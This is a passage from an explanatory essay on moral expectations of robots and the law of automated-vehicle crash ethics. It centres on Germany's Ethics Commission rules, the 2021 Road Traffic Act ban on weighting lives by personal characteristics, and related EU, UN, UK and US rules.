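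In these stories, saving more people requires action, so participants might just dislike a robot that does nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) rules out that explanation with a case in which a lifeguard acts either way. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three fall into the water, and the lifeguard can save either the motorboaters or the fisherman. In the first experiment, participants judged a robot lifeguard more harshly for saving the two who caused the accident, but did not do so for a human. A web survey of about 19,000 people also found a preference for a robot that saves the innocent person. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred the robot to save two. People seem to hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out in the case, not to utilitarianism in particular.

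A triage robot that treats patients by medical need alone would sometimes save the person who caused the accident, and many people would judge it harshly for that. According to research that Chen and Xie cite, people are more likely to prefer fairness to the greatest total benefit when an AI distributes scarce resources than when a human does.

Whether designers should follow these expectations depends on the reasons for them. A stricter standard for robots makes sense if it reflects a real difference between robots and people. Engineers have time to think, a robot doesn't panic, and one decision about its software applies to thousands of cases. These differences justify demanding more care and consistency from the people who build robots, but they don't show that a guilty motorboater's life counts for less when the lifeguard is a machine.

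The effect of appearance has no such justification. The four miners face the same danger whether or not the robot has a human-looking face. If designers let the robot's appearance affect the rule, a company could make its robot's failures look more forgivable by changing its face.

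## What laws and official guidelines require

In Germany, a company may not program a driverless car to spare an eight-year-old girl over an 80-year-old pedestrian because of their ages, even if most people would prefer it. Parliament made this the law in 2021, on the advice of a government commission.

### The German Ethics Commission

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The other members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic bishop, a former federal prosecutor, senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motoring club and a federation of consumer groups. Only one member was a woman, and none came from an organisation for pedestrians, children or older people.

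The members met from September 2016, test-drove automated cars and heard nine outside speakers, including ethicists, engineers and a managing director of the car industry's association. Their account of the procedure does not include a public consultation, although the Moral Machine was collecting answers throughout. They published 20 rules in June 2017, and the government adopted an action plan to implement them that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

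Rule 7 gives human life priority over everything else. A car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. The Commission saw that this could go wrong, for instance if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill or a crash cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. When no person is at risk, the Commission would protect highly developed animals before ordinary property.

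In an unavoidable accident, Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Status and occupation are not on the list, but "any distinction" probably covers them. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked one of the members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that it should not decide by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable.

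The rule is less clear about numbers, because it forbids "offsetting" victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Commission explains the difference by when the decision is made. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state would be using the innocent passengers merely as a means to save others. Programmers, unlike the air force, do not know who will be in danger. The Commission reasoned that if their program lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the person it eventually kills. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

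The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose that in every emergency a car must hit either a lone pedestrian or a group of three, and it always hits the lone pedestrian. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of dying, compared with 50% if the car tosses a coin. But someone who often walks alone, and so would be the lone pedestrian six times out of ten, has a 60% chance of dying and would be safer with the coin toss.

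The same condition helps explain why the Commission was stricter about age than about numbers. Few people can predict whether they will be in the larger group, but an 80-year-old knows that a rule favouring the young will raise her risk.

The members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger. They thought it might be reasonable to require the option that kills the fewest people, but they called for more research. Lin's case of the girl and the older woman is of this kind, because the car kills both if it drives straight on. Under a majority view among the members, the car might have had to hit only one of them, but rule 9 would still have prohibited it from using age to choose which.

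Rule 8 adds a reason for caution about any such program. Under German law, it is unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court may find him not culpable. Judges decide this afterwards, knowing the circumstances, and the Commission doubted that programmers could turn such decisions into a general instruction in advance.

### The law of 2021

The legal provision comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving. Parliament passed it almost unchanged, and it has been in force since July 2021. Section 1e(2), number 2, of the Road Traffic Act now requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

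1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it must harm one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it must endanger one human life or another, it provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The third requirement applies only when danger to somebody's life is unavoidable, so it doesn't cover ordinary driving or a choice between minor injuries. It doesn't name any characteristics. The government's explanatory memorandum lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, but introduces them with "for instance", which suggests that the ban also covers wealth or occupation.

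Parliament left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, so the Act neither forbids nor requires a car to sacrifice one person to save five. The government argued that detailed rules for individual dilemmas would always leave gaps, so it preferred a general framework for programmers.

A decree of June 2022 filled one of these gaps. Under the decree, a car that can protect its passengers' lives only by endangering other people's must not rank the others below the passengers. This rule appears to outlaw ethical knob settings that give the passenger's life a weight above 0.5, but allow altruistic ones.

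| | Ethics Commission, 2017 | Act, 2021 | Decree, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | advice | binding | binding |
| Age and other personal features | no distinction | no weighting | no further rule |
| Fewer deaths | may be justifiable, but no offsetting | no specific rule | no specific rule |
| Passengers and others | people who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people | no specific rule | others must not rank below passengers |

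The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves each type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. According to the memorandum, if the authority cannot yet test a requirement, the manufacturer's declaration is enough for a transitional period.

Before the vote, the consumer federation vzbv, whose chairman had sat on the Ethics Commission, told parliament that the bill was unconvincing. It objected, among other things, that private owners would have to take on liability for a system too complex for them, and it warned against rushing through such far-reaching rules.

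The Act has governed very few cars so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), companies may run driverless vehicles only in areas that the authorities have approved. As of May 2026, nobody had introduced them in significant numbers, though many cities were testing them in public transport. The report describes a bill then before parliament as bringing the Road Traffic Act's terms for levels of automation into line with international usage. Section 1e applies only to vehicles that can drive without a driver in an approved area. Cars whose drivers must still be ready to take over fall under older sections of the Act.

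### European and international rules

The European Commission formed a group of independent experts in 2019 (ERTICO, *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility*). Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 non-binding recommendations.

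The group wanted the outcome of a dilemma to follow from how the car distributes risk all the time, rather than from rules for each crash. That distribution should aim to improve safety and treat different kinds of road user equally. The group also accepted that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as everyone else. Unlike the German ban, this approach covers how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist.

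The European Union then adopted a binding ban similar to Germany's. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, or ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside. According to the German research service, manufacturers could still get approval under this regulation only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

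The first United Nations regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane. Government representatives negotiated it in a UN forum on vehicle rules. It requires the car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. A car following that rule would not swerve into a pensioner to avoid a child, or the reverse, because the swerve would cause another collision.

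Britain's Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 after a review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies for law reform, which held three public consultations. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and to consult businesses, road users and road-safety groups on it. The principles must be designed to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government issued a call for evidence on them in June 2025.

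Automated cars can be safer than human drivers overall and still put some people at greater risk. Suppose a city's drivers kill 90 adult pedestrians and ten children each year. After automated cars replace them, adult deaths fall to 40 but child deaths rise to 15. Total deaths fall by 45%, so the cars might pass as much safer than human drivers despite killing 50% more children. The principles would rule this out only if they covered the distribution of risk as well as the total. Germany's decree has the same weakness. Its tests must show that an autonomous vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers, but it doesn't require a separate result for children.

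In 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued voluntary guidance asking manufacturers to consider ethics and to openly resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The agency dropped the ethics item from its 2017 revision, leaving it for further discussion. American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, so no federal official approves a car's software before sale, whereas the German authority does.

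Other official guidance for developers is not binding. China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation in July 2025. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 39003 in 2023. It recommends ways for companies to consider ethical questions during design but does not recommend particular outcomes, so a company could follow it and still decide either way on whether age should affect whom a vehicle saves.

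### What a ban can and cannot do

German law bans weighting people's lives by age in an unavoidable accident, which rules out the most direct kind of ranking. A programmer can't give a child a weight of 1.5 and a pensioner a weight of 1, even if a manager asks for it.

It is less clear whether software may use age to estimate the probability of death. Software that ignores age, like the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, underestimates the risk to frail older people. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, so it seems to rule out correcting the estimate. The Act forbids only weighting, and a company could argue that a more accurate estimate is not a weight. On that reading, German law lets a car use age to estimate risk, which usually protects older people, but not to give priority to the young.

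A network that turns images directly into steering may have learned to react differently to children without anybody intending it. It is debatable whether such a network "provides for" a weighting, in the Act's words. Regulators could at least test for the effect by running each simulated emergency twice, once with a child and once with an adult of the same height in the same place, and counting how often the car hits each. About 1,600 runs with a child and 1,600 with an adult would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

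A ban on ranking lives doesn't correct a detector that misses more children than adults, and companies that misunderstand the ban could make the problem harder to fix. Engineers need images labelled by age to find the gap, but a cautious legal department might tell them to delete those labels. Neither rule 9 nor the Act requires that, since both concern what the car does in an emergency, not how its makers test it.

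A ban on using age also does nothing about unequal exposure to risk. The Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit a child outside a school. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking would have stopped a car that started at 15.9 miles per hour (√(17² − 6²)). If the car had been traveling at 15, the limit when children were present, and had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would probably have stopped just before it reached the child. A ban would have changed nothing, because age played no part in the car's decision to brake.

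### The ban and the preference for children

Whether the ban on age goes against public opinion depends on which answers the survey allows. Most people spare the child when forced to choose, but many choose to have the car ignore age when that is an option.

Those who would permit the preference can argue that the ban results in more years of life lost. In the earlier example, the child has 70 years left and the 80-year-old has nine. A car that ignores age will hit the child in about half of such emergencies, so always sparing the child would save an average of 30 more years of life each time. They can also cite the fair innings argument.

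But the gain depends on recognising age correctly. If the software confuses the two people one time in ten, the average gain falls from 30 years to 24. If it is right only six times in ten, which is possible at night or when people are facing away, the gain is six years. Even for that smaller gain, every car would have to estimate the age of everyone it passes, although hardly any of those people will ever be in such an emergency.

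Supporters of the ban also object that older people would bear the extra risk and could not outvote the majority. A company allowed to rank people by age would have less reason to refuse other criteria, such as health, which also predicts remaining years of life.

How easily Germany's ban could be repealed depends on the legal argument for it. The government's memorandum derives the limits on such programming mainly from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. The guarantee of dignity cannot be amended, so no majority could legalise ranking by age if it violates dignity. If the ban is only a sensible policy, parliament could repeal it, for instance because machines had become better at recognising age or public opinion had become clearer. Ranking by age is harder to call a violation of dignity than ranking by status, since everyone who lives long enough is both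 young and old at some point.

Companies can act on much of the public's concern for children without breaking the ban. Rule 9 and the third requirement of section 1e apply only once harm is unavoidable. Until then, a car may slow down near a playground or leave a child more room than an adult. Under the Commission's rule 5, cars should drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible.
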